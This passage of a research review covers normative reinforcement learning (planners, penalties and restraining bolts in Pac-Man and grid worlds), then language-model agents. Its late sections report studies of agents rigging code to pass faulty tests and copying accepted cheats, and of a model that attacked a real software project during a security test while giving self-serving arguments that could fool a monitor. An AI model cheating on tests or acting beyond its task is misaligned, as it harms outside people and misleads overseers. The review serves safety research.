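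The Gardener results don't include how often the agent reached its target or how long it took, so we can't tell how much of its task it gave up to spare the plants. They also leave out the smallest possible number of kills on each board. Some targets may be reachable only over a plant, so 2.7 kills could be close to the best possible result or well short of it. On the boards without frogs, an ordinary shortest-path algorithm with a map of the whole board could compute the minimum by treating each plant as a very long detour.

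### Pac-Man

The Pac-Man tests used three mazes and 1,000 games per setting. The table shows the medium maze, which has two ghosts, and the largest, which has four. For "vegetarian", the table leaves out the blue ghost, which Adam and Eiter allow Pac-Man to eat.

| Maze | Planner | Ghosts eaten, vegan | Wins | Score | Forbidden ghosts eaten, vegetarian | Wins | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
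| Medium | None | 1.65 | 92% | 1,559 | 0.82 | 92% | 1,559 |
| Medium | Radius 3, horizon 1 | 0.05 | 91% | 1,204 | 0.00 | 90% | 1,343 |
| Medium | Radius 5, horizon 6 | 0.02 | 95% | 1,257 | 0.00 | 90% | 1,340 |
| Largest | None | 2.28 | 81% | 2,581 | 1.68 | 81% | 2,581 |
| Largest | Radius 3, horizon 1 | 0.07 | 76% | 2,014 | 0.03 | 78% | 2,139 |
| Largest | Radius 5, horizon 6 | 0.03 | 88% | 2,212 | 0.02 | 83% | 2,243 |

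In this experiment, one step of lookahead achieved nearly all of the reduction in ghosts eaten. In the largest maze, it cut the number from 2.28 per game to 0.07, and the best setting reached 0.03. The one-step planner is equivalent to the normative supervisor, and the two gave similar results. In a similar game with two ghosts, Pac-Man ate 0.043 ghosts per game and won 90.7% of games when the supervisor of Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues enforced the "vegan" norm.

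One step is enough because Pac-Man is rarely trapped. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues proved that in the two-ghost game, he always has a compliant move unless he is caught between two scared ghosts or one blocks his way out of a dead end. They found him trapped in a dead end once in 2,000 games. Pac-Man can also stand still, which the agent in Gardener can't do.

In the largest maze under "vegan", one-step planning lowered the win rate from 81% to 76%, while six-step planning with the wider window raised it to 88%. With 1,000 games per setting, this difference is too large to be chance. Adam and Eiter don't explain it. Perhaps when Pac-Man keeps his distance from scared ghosts, he is also further away when they stop being scared and can kill him again. That would fit the "vegetarian" results, where he still pursued the blue ghost and his win rate rose less or not at all.

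Pac-Man's score fell even though he won more often, because he ate fewer ghosts. At the best setting in the largest maze, he ate 2.25 fewer ghosts per game, which lowered his score by 450 points at 200 points per ghost. A win adds 500 points and a defeat subtracts 500, so winning 7 percentage points more often added about 70 points. Together, these changes should lower the score by about 380 points, and the actual drop was 369. The planner seems to have reduced the score by almost nothing beyond the points that the norm rules out.

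Speed wasn't a problem either. With at most four ghosts to consider, the average time to compute a plan never exceeded 54 milliseconds.

The "vegan" norm is easy to satisfy, however. Adam and Eiter also tested an agent that couldn't see when ghosts were scared. It avoided all ghosts and was almost compliant without a planner. A comparable agent in the experiments of Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues ate 0.067 ghosts per game and averaged 1,208 points, while the ghost-eating agent under supervision ate 0.043 and averaged 1,210. Someone who knew the norm before training could have got nearly the same behaviour by hiding from the agent whether ghosts were scared.

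### Network caching

The third test uses a content-centric network instead of a grid. In such a network, computers request data by name rather than by location, so any router that has kept a copy can answer. Adam and Eiter simulated a network with five consumers, five routers and three providers, and applied norms to one router that all traffic had to pass through. This router could store 18 packages. The norms prohibited it from keeping news, which had low priority, for more than 10 time steps, and from deleting government content, which had high priority, within 20 time steps.

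The router's existing policy deleted whichever package had gone unused the longest. The planner looked three steps ahead. Each of the five scenarios lasted 30 seconds and had a different pattern of requests. Each cell in the table shows the result without the planner, then with it. A cache hit is a request that the router answers from its own storage.

| Scenario | Violations, news kept too long | Violations, government content deleted too early | Cache hits |
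|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 504 → 52 | 20 → 0 | 2 → 2 |
| 2 | 1,419 → 76 | 20 → 0 | 2 → 2 |
| 3 | 271 → 52 | 95 → 88 | 7 → 8 |
| 4 | 744 → 62 | 53 → 0 | 4 → 5 |
| 5 | 2,352 → 128 | 99 → 0 | 10 → 7 |

Across all five scenarios, violations involving news fell by 93%. Early deletions of government content stopped except in scenario 3, where they hardly fell because consumers requested so much government content that it filled the cache. The cache holds only 18 packages, and the router had to keep each government package for 20 steps. When it also had to store new ones that kept arriving, no planner could have prevented early deletions, whatever its horizon.

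The planner's effect on the network's performance is unclear because there were so few cache hits, with 25 in total without the planner and 24 with it, from 1,840 packages. Adam and Eiter leave a fuller study to future work. The experiment shows that the planner works outside grid games, but it doesn't test the planner together with reinforcement learning, because the original policy was a fixed rule rather than a learned one.

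### Did the agents recover?

Adam and Eiter assume that a triggering violation has already occurred, so the planner is active from the first move and the tests mostly measure how well it avoids violations.

This makes little difference for killing plants and eating ghosts, because each violation ends immediately. It matters for violations that last, such as driving on the wrong side of the road. The agent then has to act to end the violation, and a planner that is good at avoiding violations might be poor at ending them.

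The caching test comes closest to measuring this. The simulation recorded 2,352 news violations in a scenario with 419 packages, so each overdue package apparently counts again at every step until the router deletes it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from ending violations sooner, but the totals don't show whether fewer packages became overdue or packages stayed overdue for less time.

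A taxi simulation by Neufeld and van Berkel shows how an experiment could separate the two. When a hurricane starts, the taxi has to be in a safe place. It usually isn't, so it is immediately in violation, and a contrary-to-duty obligation requires it to head towards safety. A similar pair of norms requires a taxi with a passenger to be at the destination or, failing that, to head there. The researchers counted violations of each norm over 100 episodes, with and without a module that, like the normative supervisor, checks one step at a time:

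| Measure, average per episode | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| Not in a safe place | 10.01 | 7.98 |
| Not heading towards safety | 6.97 | 0.0 |
| Not at the destination | 2.66 | 6.24 |
| Not heading towards the destination | 0.39 | 0.0 |
| Passenger delivered | 98% | 55% |

The module achieved more than the first row alone suggests. The second row shows that the taxi always headed for safety when it had to, and that the remaining violations mostly occurred on the way there. But the module also sometimes left the taxi waiting in a safe place until the episode ended, with its passenger undelivered. Nobody has reported a test of this kind for emergency plans with a longer horizon.

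### When the planner's model is wrong

In all three experiments, the planner had a model of how the environment works. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler acknowledge that policy fixes are limited because they need such a model and apply only to maintenance norms.

Schmitt's thesis, *Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP-Planning on RL-Training for the FrozenLake and Extensions* (2025), supervised by Eiter, suggests the effect a poor model can have. An agent has to cross a slippery frozen lake without falling into holes. A second figure, the traverser, moves around the lake, and some cracked tiles give way if both stand on them. Schmitt's planner used a model in which the agent never slipped and the traverser stood still.

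One of the methods Schmitt tested, also called policy fixing, checks the next few moves that the Q-table recommends. If they would break a norm, the planner computes a new path and the agent takes the first step of that path. This made nearly all the learned policies worse. In one configuration, the average return fell from 0.54 to 0.22, where a run scores 1 if the agent reaches the goal and 0 if it fails. The agent also left the safe part of the lake 2.16 times per run, up from 0.68.

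The agent also had so many norms that it was nearly always about to break one, so the planner kept overriding what the agent had learned. Schmitt suggests that only critical norms should trigger a new plan, but that the plan should take all norms into account. The program in the thesis also differed from Adam and Eiter's, which checks a plan against every move a frog might make, so the thesis doesn't refute their results. It does show that replanning can do harm when the model leaves out something important.

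### Comparisons still to be made

The comparison with an agent that doesn't know the norms shows that planning is better than doing nothing, but not how it compares with retraining. In the 2026 experiments of Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, agents trained with the "vegan" norm committed fewer than 0.01 violations per game, compared with about 3.7 for agents trained without it. That looks better than the 0.03 ghosts eaten under the best emergency plans, but the maze was different and agents trained without the norm had a stronger tendency to eat ghosts. A fair test would run both methods in the same maze and count the violations committed while the new policy was still being trained, since a policy fix is meant to cover that period.

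A test of recovery would introduce the norm partway through a run, when the agent is already breaking it, and record how long the violation lasts and which other norms the agent breaks while returning to compliance. It should include the learned policy alone, a one-step supervisor and planners with longer horizons, because some agents would leave the violating state just by continuing their task. Repeating the runs with frogs that move in ways the planner's model excludes would show how quickly the benefit disappears as the model gets worse. Norms with deadlines would need a different program, because the present one cannot record that something is still due.

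## Can an agent learn in training how to respond to its own violations?

An emergency planner works out a response to a violation while the agent is running. The alternative is to train the agent with the norms in place, so that its policy already contains a response. The agent can then respond as fast as it takes any other action, without a solver or a model of its environment. This only works if the training signal distinguishes good responses to violations from bad ones, which is hard to arrange.

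### A separate value for violations

In 2022, Neufeld proposed giving the agent two sets of Q-values. The first, $Q_x$, estimates future reward from the task, as usual. The second, $Q_N$, estimates future punishment from a separate function:

$$R_N(s,a) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if action } a \text{ violates the norms in state } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

During training, the normative supervisor determines which actions count as violations. The agent keeps only the actions with the highest $Q_N$, and among those takes the one with the highest $Q_x$. The designer doesn't have to work out how large the punishment should be, because changing it from −1 to −50 would multiply every $Q_N$ by 50 and leave the order of the actions unchanged.

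Neufeld trained agents for 9,000 games in a tiny version of Pac-Man, with 15 cells and one ghost that Pac-Man was not supposed to eat, and tested them for 1,000 games:

| Violation values in training | Supervisor during play | Wins | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Yes | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| No | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

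The supervisor alone enforced the norm perfectly but made the agent play very badly, because the policy didn't account for the moves the supervisor would block. With training alone, the agent still committed one violation in every seven games. Combining the two gave the best results on every measure except violations, because Pac-Man ate one ghost when he collided with it just as he reached the power pellet.

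The method fails on contrary-to-duty obligations. For example, a travelling merchant should avoid dangerous areas, but if bandits attack him in one, he should hand over his goods. Once he is in a dangerous area, handing over the goods breaks one norm and fighting breaks two. But $R_N$ is −1 in both cases, so the two actions tie on $Q_N$ and he chooses by ordinary reward. He fights because that lets him keep the goods. Neufeld predicted this kind of failure in 2022, and *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) confirmed it with a merchant who learned the right route but still fought when attacked.

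### Counting violations

The 2024 remedy is to record how many norms each action violates in each state. The agent still starts with the actions that have the highest $Q_N$, but then keeps those with the fewest immediate violations and chooses among these by ordinary reward. Handing over the goods violates one norm and fighting violates two, so the retrained merchant gave up his goods.

The agent can also break a norm deliberately to avoid breaking it more often later. On a map with four dangerous areas, the merchant could avoid the second one, but the detour led through two others. He entered the second area and handed over his goods there. A one-step supervisor would have sent him on the detour, since its first move breaks no norm.

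Neufeld proves that this policy minimises the expected number of steps on which the agent violates a norm, with later steps discounted. Minimising violating steps can lead to more violations in total. Suppose one route breaks five norms on its first step, another breaks one norm on each of its first two steps, and neither breaks any after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first has a $Q_N$ of −1 and the second −1.9, so the agent takes the route with five violations. The number of violations affects the agent's choice only when actions tie exactly on $Q_N$. Ties are common in a small board game, but estimates that an agent learns in an unpredictable environment will seldom be exactly equal.

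Running a theorem prover at every training step is slow, so Neufeld also computed its results in advance for each action and each combination of labels that the norms mention, and stored them in a table. For the merchant, this took 484 milliseconds and cut the time for 3,000 training games from 4.5 seconds to 0.02 seconds. The table doubles in size with each additional label.

### Why rewarding compliance makes an agent stall

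Counting violations doesn't help with deadlines, because the theorem prover checks only one state and one action at a time. The restraining bolt of De Giacomo and colleagues uses automata to keep track of the past. It pairs each temporal-logic formula with an extra reward, which the agent receives whenever its history so far satisfies the formula.

Rewarding an agent for complying with a conditional norm is a problem because the agent also complies whenever the condition is absent. Ciabattoni and Neufeld's AIhub article gives the example of a rule that cars must stop if there are pedestrians at a crossing. A car rewarded for complying would earn the reward at every moment when no pedestrian is there, and could earn more by making its journey last longer.

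Neufeld and colleagues showed in 2024 that there may be no reward that avoids this. In their example, bandits are attacking the merchant, and a rock with ore, a tree and the market lie ahead. He gets 50 points for each resource he extracts and 100 for each one he delivers. A norm forbids taking wood from trees, and he earns $r$ for each step he complies. He can fight his way out and deliver either the ore alone or both the ore and the wood. Or he can stay and make 15 hopeless attempts to escape, after which he loses 50 points.

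With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, leaving the wood alone is worth more than taking it only if

$$r > 50 + 100\gamma^6 \approx 103.1$$

But delivering the ore brings ten compliance rewards and stalling brings fifteen, so he finishes the trip only if $r$ is below about 60.0. No value of $r$ meets both conditions. With a discount factor of 0.8, any $r$ between about 76 and 123 would meet both, but the designer may already have tuned the discount factor for the agent's main task.

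Suppose instead that the merchant loses $r$ points when he takes wood and gets nothing for complying. The first condition stays the same, and the second disappears because delivering the ore is worth about 75 points and stalling about −10, whatever the value of $r$. Any penalty above 103.1 therefore produces the right behaviour.

### How a normative restraining bolt works

This inversion is what Neufeld and colleagues call a normative restraining bolt. The designer attaches a penalty $r_i$ to each norm's violation formula, and the agent's reward at each step becomes

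$$R' = R - \sum_{i \in V} r_i$$

where $R$ is the ordinary reward and $V$ is the set of norms whose automata have just reached their violated state.

Since each norm has its own penalty, a contrary-to-duty obligation still matters after the agent has broken the primary norm. The merchant is penalized 5 points for being in a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over his goods during an attack, so he loses 125 points if he fights and 5 if he negotiates. The second penalty only has to outweigh what he gains by keeping his goods, so its size doesn't mean that fighting is 24 times as bad as entering the area.

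Permissions work by cancelling penalties. In one test, taking wood carried a penalty of 100 points, but a second formula gave the 100 points back if the merchant had no wood yet, and he took wood exactly once.

The reset after each violation also gives the agent a reason to end violations quickly, which Recovery RL's risk estimate did not. A maintenance norm's automaton returns to its previous state after a violation, so it registers another at the next step unless the agent has returned to compliance. With a penalty of 5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted penalties total $5 + 4.5 = 9.5$ for a violation that lasts two steps and 50 for one that never ends.

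After a missed deadline, however, the automaton returns to its initial state. The merchant who isn't at the market by sundown is penalized once and then has no reason under that norm to go there at all. The reset makes every achievement obligation lapse at its deadline. For a duty that persists past the deadline, such as acknowledging a complaint, the designer would have to add another norm that penalizes each further step of delay.

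### Deriving penalties from a ranking

The penalties in these tests came from trial and error, which gets harder when norms conflict. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) instead calculates them using multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL). The designer ranks the norms and places the agent's task last, and the agent learns separate Q-values for each norm. An algorithm called convex hull value iteration then finds all the policies that would be optimal under some choice of penalties, and a linear program finds the smallest penalties that make the desired policy optimal.

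Suppose the merchant has three routes, and meeting the deadline ranks above avoiding danger:

| Route | Deadlines missed | Dangerous areas entered | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 1 | 60 |
| Profitable | 0 | 2 | 100 |
| Safe | 1 | 0 | 80 |

The short route ranks first because it meets the deadline with the least danger. Let $d$ be the penalty for entering a dangerous area and $m$ the penalty for missing the deadline. The short route beats the profitable one if $60 - d > 100 - 2d$, so $d$ must be more than 40. It beats the safe one if $60 - d > 80 - m$, so $m$ must be more than $d + 20$. For example, $d = 41$ and $m = 62$ satisfy both conditions.

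In the researchers' test of such a conflict, the merchant entered one dangerous area because he would otherwise have been stuck at the start and missed the deadline. He then avoided a second area, although going through it would have earned him more. According to the AIhub article, an agent that learns optimal behaviour under these penalties is guaranteed to violate the norms as little as possible, giving priority to the highest-ranked norms. The designer can also switch individual norms off and on again, but only norms that someone anticipated before training, because the agent has no Q-values for any others.

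The resources required for the calculation grow exponentially with the number of states, and finding penalties for just two norms in the merchant's small world took up to 256 GB of memory.

### When a strict ranking stops an agent from acting

A strict ranking has another problem, which more memory wouldn't solve. In their 2026 paper on deep learning, Neufeld and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. The car can avoid all risk of a collision only by staying in the garage. Under a strict ranking, no amount of usefulness can make up for even a tiny extra risk, so the car never leaves.

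Neufeld saw something similar in 2022. When avoiding violations had strict priority in a full-sized Pac-Man maze, Pac-Man stayed in his starting position, where he could never eat a ghost. Using a weighted sum of the two values instead got him moving again, and he won 91.9% of games and ate about 0.03 ghosts per game.

The 2026 paper therefore scores whole policies with a softer ranking:

$$\zeta = \frac{\text{average return}}{\text{highest possible return}} + \sum_i b^{w(i)} c_i$$

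Here $c_i$ is the proportion of possible violations of norm $i$ that the agent avoids, and $w(i)$ is the norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms. The number $b$ sets how much each rank outweighs the one below it.

Suppose policy A avoids 97% of possible violations of the more important norm and 50% of those of the other, while policy B avoids 96% and 90%. With $b = 10$, the norms contribute $97 + 5 = 102$ to A's score and $96 + 9 = 105$ to B's, so B scores higher. With $b = 100$, they contribute 9,750 and 9,690, so A scores higher. A strict ranking would also choose A, giving up 40 percentage points on the less important norm to gain one on the more important norm. In the Pac-Man tests, raising $b$ similarly made compliance with the top norm slightly better and compliance with the next much worse.

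This score is used only to choose penalties. A search program proposes a set of penalties between 50 and 5,000, the researchers train agents with them, and the resulting score guides the next proposal. For the "vegan" norm alone, the best penalty was 1,637, but raising the penalty beyond a certain size made little difference to violations or game scores. When norms conflict, their penalties have to be balanced. When the penalty for eating ghosts was too high, Pac-Man missed more deadlines for eating one. The researchers also ran the search on the merchant's world as a check. The search found different penalties from the exact calculation, but they led to the same policy.

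### Stopping after eating a ghost

A Q-table needs an entry for every state, which is impossible in a full game of Pac-Man. The 2026 agents instead use neural networks, which take the current state of each norm's automaton as an extra input. Neufeld and colleagues tried two standard learning methods: a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q-values, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly.

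Their most demanding test starts from the conflict between "vegan" and "hungry", the duty to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100. It adds a contrary-to-duty obligation to stop for a turn after eating a ghost, which the conflict ensures will come up. The best Pac-Man can do is eat one ghost in time and then stop. The results are averages per game, over 20 trained policies and 10,000 games for each:

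| Agent | Missed the deadline | Ghosts eaten | Failed to stop | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no norms | 0.65 | 3.71 | 3.43 | 84% |
| PPO, no norms | 0.73 | 3.64 | 3.39 | 85% |
| DQN, three norms | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0 | 77% |
| PPO, three norms | 0.03 | 1.10 | 0.003 | 90% |

Both agents learned the response almost perfectly. The PPO agent failed to stop about once for every 340 ghosts it ate, and the DQN agent always stopped. The DQN agent also handled the conflict far better with the duty to stop than without it, when it lost most of its games. The paper doesn't explain why, but the researchers searched for penalties separately for each set of norms, so the second search may have found better ones.

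Stopping is an easy duty, though. It takes one move, loses the agent one point and is due immediately. The agent also gets plenty of practice, because the deadline pushes it into a violation in nearly every game. With "vegan" as the only norm, the trained agents hardly ever ate a ghost. If the duty to stop were added to that norm alone, the agent would have fewer and fewer chances to practise it as training went on. This is a general problem with learning from penalties, since the better an agent gets at avoiding violations, the less it learns about responding to them. Starting some training games in the middle of a violation would help, but these experiments didn't do that.

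Learning from the raw screen image was harder. A DQN agent learned "vegan" this way and ate fewer than one ghost in a thousand games. But training failed for every set of norms that combined the deadline with a ban on eating ghosts, including the one with the duty to stop. The researchers blame the long delay between the decision not to eat a ghost and the penalty for missing the deadline.

What an agent can learn also depends on what its inputs distinguish. In the 2022 experiments, permission to eat blue ghosts changed nothing at first, because the agent's inputs gave the number of ghosts nearby but not their colour. After Neufeld separated the colours in the inputs, the agent ate 0.81 blue ghosts and 0.02 orange ones per game.

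### Emergency plans as lessons

An agent can also learn from a planner. Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *OFTEN-DEEPRL*, use emergency plans as demonstrations to fine-tune a deep-learning policy, so that the corrections become part of what the agent has learned. The 2026 paper by Neufeld and colleagues compares restraining bolts with this method and with emergency plans alone:

| Method | Vegan violations | Wins | Score | Vegetarian violations | Wins | Score |
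|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining bolts, PPO | 0.005 | 89% | 839 | 0.024 | 88% | 963 |
| Restraining bolts, DQN | 0.009 | 93% | 869 | 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 89% | 825 | 0.03 | 88% | 1,139 |
| Emergency plans only | 0.19 | 88% | 793 | 0.05 | 74% | 900 |

Fine-tuning on the plans cut "vegan" violations by about two thirds compared with planning alone, and raised the "vegetarian" win rate from 74% to 88%. Restraining bolts did clearly better than both on "vegan" and about as well as OFTEN-DEEPRL on "vegetarian". The PPO agent had the fewest violations, but it ate only 0.73 permitted ghosts per game, compared with 1.90 for the DQN agent, probably because the PPO agent had trouble distinguishing the two ghosts.

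The comparison isn't entirely even. The researchers took the figures for the two planning methods from the OFTEN-DEEPRL paper rather than rerunning them, and their own agents trained on more games. On the other hand, a training step that involves a planner takes considerably longer. Like the planner it uses, OFTEN-DEEPRL also needs a model and handles only maintenance norms.

### What a bad model teaches

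A policy that learns from a planner can learn the planner's mistakes. In Schmitt's thesis on the frozen lake, the planner suggested moves during training as well as correcting them afterwards. Schmitt left the wandering traverser's movements out of the planner's model, hoping the agent would learn about them through its own exploration. It didn't, and the trained policies kept running into the traverser.

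Penalties worked better because they were based on what happened on the lake rather than on the model. On one map, subtracting points for violations raised the average return from 0.55 to 0.74 and reduced the number of times the agent shared a tile with the traverser from 0.41 to 0.22 per run. Correcting the policy with the faulty planner had cut the return on the same map by more than half.

The agent had more trouble with the contrary-to-duty norms. One of them required it to go back if it left the safe part of the lake. On that map, penalties barely reduced how often it failed to do so, from 0.13 to 0.11 times per run. On a smaller map, penalties reduced encounters with the traverser from 0.46 to 0.14, but the agent left the safe area more often (6.22 times per run instead of 4.14) and failed to return slightly more often. It seems to have avoided the traverser at the expense of the other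 norms.

Schmitt also tried a simple filter that allowed only the moves with the fewest violations. When it enforced just the contrary-to-duty norms, failures to return fell from 0.44 to 0.09 per run. When it enforced all the norms plus a duty to keep moving towards the goal, failures rose from 0.10 to 0.63. The results vary a lot from run to run, but failures may have risen in the second case because going back to safety often means moving away from the goal, and a filter that gives every norm the same weight doesn't prioritize the return.

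Another form of penalty, based only on the agent's position, couldn't express these norms, because whether the agent ought to turn back depends on where it has just been, and Schmitt's states didn't record that. An automaton for each norm would have kept track of it.

### Training or planning?

Planning has a clear advantage when a norm is added while the agent is running. Once someone has encoded the norm, the next plan can take it into account, while a restraining bolt needs new penalties and hours of new training. The ordered version shortens the retraining time only for norms it already includes.

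Over a longer period, training can take less time overall than planning, because it is done once while planning is repeated at every move. In Adam and Eiter's Pac-Man tests, a plan took at most 54 milliseconds on average, so a five-hour training run takes as long as about 330,000 plans, ignoring differences in hardware and the much longer time needed to search for penalties. Planning is better for an agent that makes a few thousand decisions before its next update, and training is better for one that makes millions or has to react within milliseconds.

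Restraining bolts don't require a model of the environment, which is an important advantage because Schmitt's planner did badly when its model was wrong. The agent does, however, need somewhere it can break the rules, because it learns the penalty for a violation by committing it. This is harmless in Pac-Man, but a self-driving car would have to learn in a simulator. A simulator is also a model that can be wrong, although its designer doesn't have to translate it into logical rules.

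The two approaches also offer different guarantees. A strict emergency plan rules out violations for the next few steps if the model is right and the planner's window covers everything that could interfere. The ordered restraining bolt covers the agent's whole future, but only if training reaches the optimal policy. With neural networks nobody can check whether it has, so the evidence for the deep version is statistical. A trained policy's violations are also harder to explain afterward, because a Q-value reflects how much punishment to expect but not which norm is behind it. Neufeld suggests rerunning the theorem prover whenever a trained agent commits a violation, to report the norms involved and the alternatives the agent had.

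The two approaches can be combined. In the 2022 tests, the trained agent with a supervisor that looked only one step ahead did better than either alone. A planner with a longer horizon could take over during violations that the agent rarely encountered in training, where its learned response is least reliable. Nobody has yet tested that combination on violations that last.

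## What happens after a violation when the agent is a language model?

The agents described so far act in worlds that someone has modelled or can easily simulate. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Developers train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, and can connect it to software tools so that it works as an agent, reading files, running programs and sending messages. Nobody can list all the states such an agent might reach, or all the possible consequences of sending an email. The agent usually has no Q-table either, so a planner can't look up its second choice of action.

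The norms are written in prose. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) includes a simulation in which agents market products on social media under rules adapted from Meta's advertising policies. Deciding whether a post is deceptive takes judgement, so a second language model reads each agent's last three rounds of actions and scores the latest round 0 for no violation, 0.5 for uncertain or 1 for a clear violation. This judge agreed with a more expensive one on 81% to 89% of agents, and it tended to miss violations rather than invent them. Violations can therefore be detected here, as they are in the games, but a recovery procedure that relies on such a judge will sometimes fail to start. OpenAI also points out that judging one action at a time isn't enough when a model works unsupervised for hours or days.

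Some violations also have permanent effects. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's context, which is the text it is working from, and the state of the outside world. Developers can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but they can undo only some changes to the world. For example, they cannot reverse a settled payment or recover a file deleted without a backup.

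### Does one violation lead to another?

The best evidence comes from programming problems with a faulty test. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task, so agents always had a way to comply. Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone.

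In one experiment, agents saw a record of a cheat that had passed the tests. 72 of 84 agents cheated when the record presented the cheat as their own earlier attempt, and all 84 cheated when it presented the same cheat as a teammate's work.

Vaid then tested whether cheating carries over to a new problem. Agents solved two problems in one conversation, and the record for the second was always empty. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty (84 conversations per group). The experiment didn't control whether agents cheated on the first problem, so the 70% combines the effects of seeing a violation and committing one.

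The carry-over seems to depend on the context. When a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's notes, the rates in the two groups were 39% and 32%, a gap that chance could explain with 168 agents in each group. In another experiment, Vaid planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, and cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. None of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem, which may be partly because no work in these networks was labeled as accepted.

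A language model's past violation can stay in its context and make the next one more likely. Recovery then has to deal with the record of the violation as well as its effects. The policy fix has a gap here because it leaves past violations out of its sum.

Correcting the record helped only partly. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. In a separate test, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. A teammate's warning was much less effective once the cheat was labeled as accepted. Among warned agents, 82% cheated in that case, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Models also differ a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

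### Does it help to tell the agent that it is doing harm?

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The project's maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reported that the attack caused no real-world harm and examined why the model had done it.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools. They stopped the recording just before the main breach, edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. The edits indicated that the maintainer was a real person and that the model was on the real internet. With about four edits, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. But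 even with 16, it continued the attack in every run.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly prohibited attacking, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%). Stating the prohibition was far more effective than giving the model facts from which it could have inferred it. The replays begin before the main breach, so they show how hard it is to interrupt a course of action but don't test whether the model would repair any damage.

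Mythos 5 often justified its actions by stating that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. An agent that reasons this way won't start a recovery procedure, because it has concluded that no violation occurred. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it.

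Five of the six other models tested also frequently attacked in replays where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, but this may be partly because it more often suspected it was being tested.

### Breaking off a harmful answer

Developers can train a model to respond to one kind of violation, a harmful answer that it has already begun. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) added a reset marker to the model's vocabulary in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*. When the model produces the marker, the software discards what the model wrote before it, and the user receives only what follows.

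Training has two stages. In the first, the model sees a request $x$ followed by the opening $u$ of an unsafe answer, and learns to continue with the reset marker $\rho$ and a safe answer $y^+$. Averaged over the training examples, it minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(\rho\, y^+ \mid x\, u) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to a text. The first term teaches it to break off, and the second teaches it to answer safely from the start. The unsafe opening appears only as something given, so the model isn't trained to write it. Each of these examples also begins inside a violation, so the model gets the practice that agents trained with restraining bolts tend to lack.

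In the second stage, the model learns from pairs of answers. It should prefer an unsafe opening, a reset and a safe answer to a complete unsafe answer. It should also prefer a plain safe answer to one that starts safely, resets and becomes unsafe. Zhang and colleagues tested two small models on 1,033 requests meant to provoke harmful answers:

| Model | Training | Unsafe answers | Answers with a reset |
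|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Both stages, no backtracking | 10.8% | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | Backtracking, first stage only | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Backtracking, both stages | 6.1% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Both stages, no backtracking | 5.2% | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Backtracking, first stage only | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | Backtracking, both stages | 1.5% | 49.9% |

The first stage alone did little, because the models hardly ever used the marker. After both stages, Llama reset half its answers, although only about one in twenty of its answers had been unsafe without backtracking. Many of the resets were therefore probably unnecessary, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models sometimes discard safe text. Users waited about a second longer for answers to these requests, but the models almost never reset on ordinary ones.

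Answers after a reset were almost always safe, even though the discarded text stays in the model's context. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, a violation in the context led to more violations. One difference is that a reset marks the earlier text as a mistake, while the record in Vaid's experiments often marked the cheat as a success. The models and tasks also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

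Restarting the whole answer is wasteful if only one sentence in several pages is a problem. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) therefore lets the model return to any point in its answer and replace what follows. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) has the model name the type of violation, then state how far to go back. Naming the type lets developers adjust how readily the model backtracks for each kind of violation.

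All these methods work on text that nobody has acted on yet. If a tool has already run the text as a command, deleting it from the context does not undo its effects.

### Undoing what the agent has done

If the agent works in a closed environment, developers can save copies of it and restore one after an error. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together, but keeps a memory of earlier attempts so that the agent doesn't repeat them.

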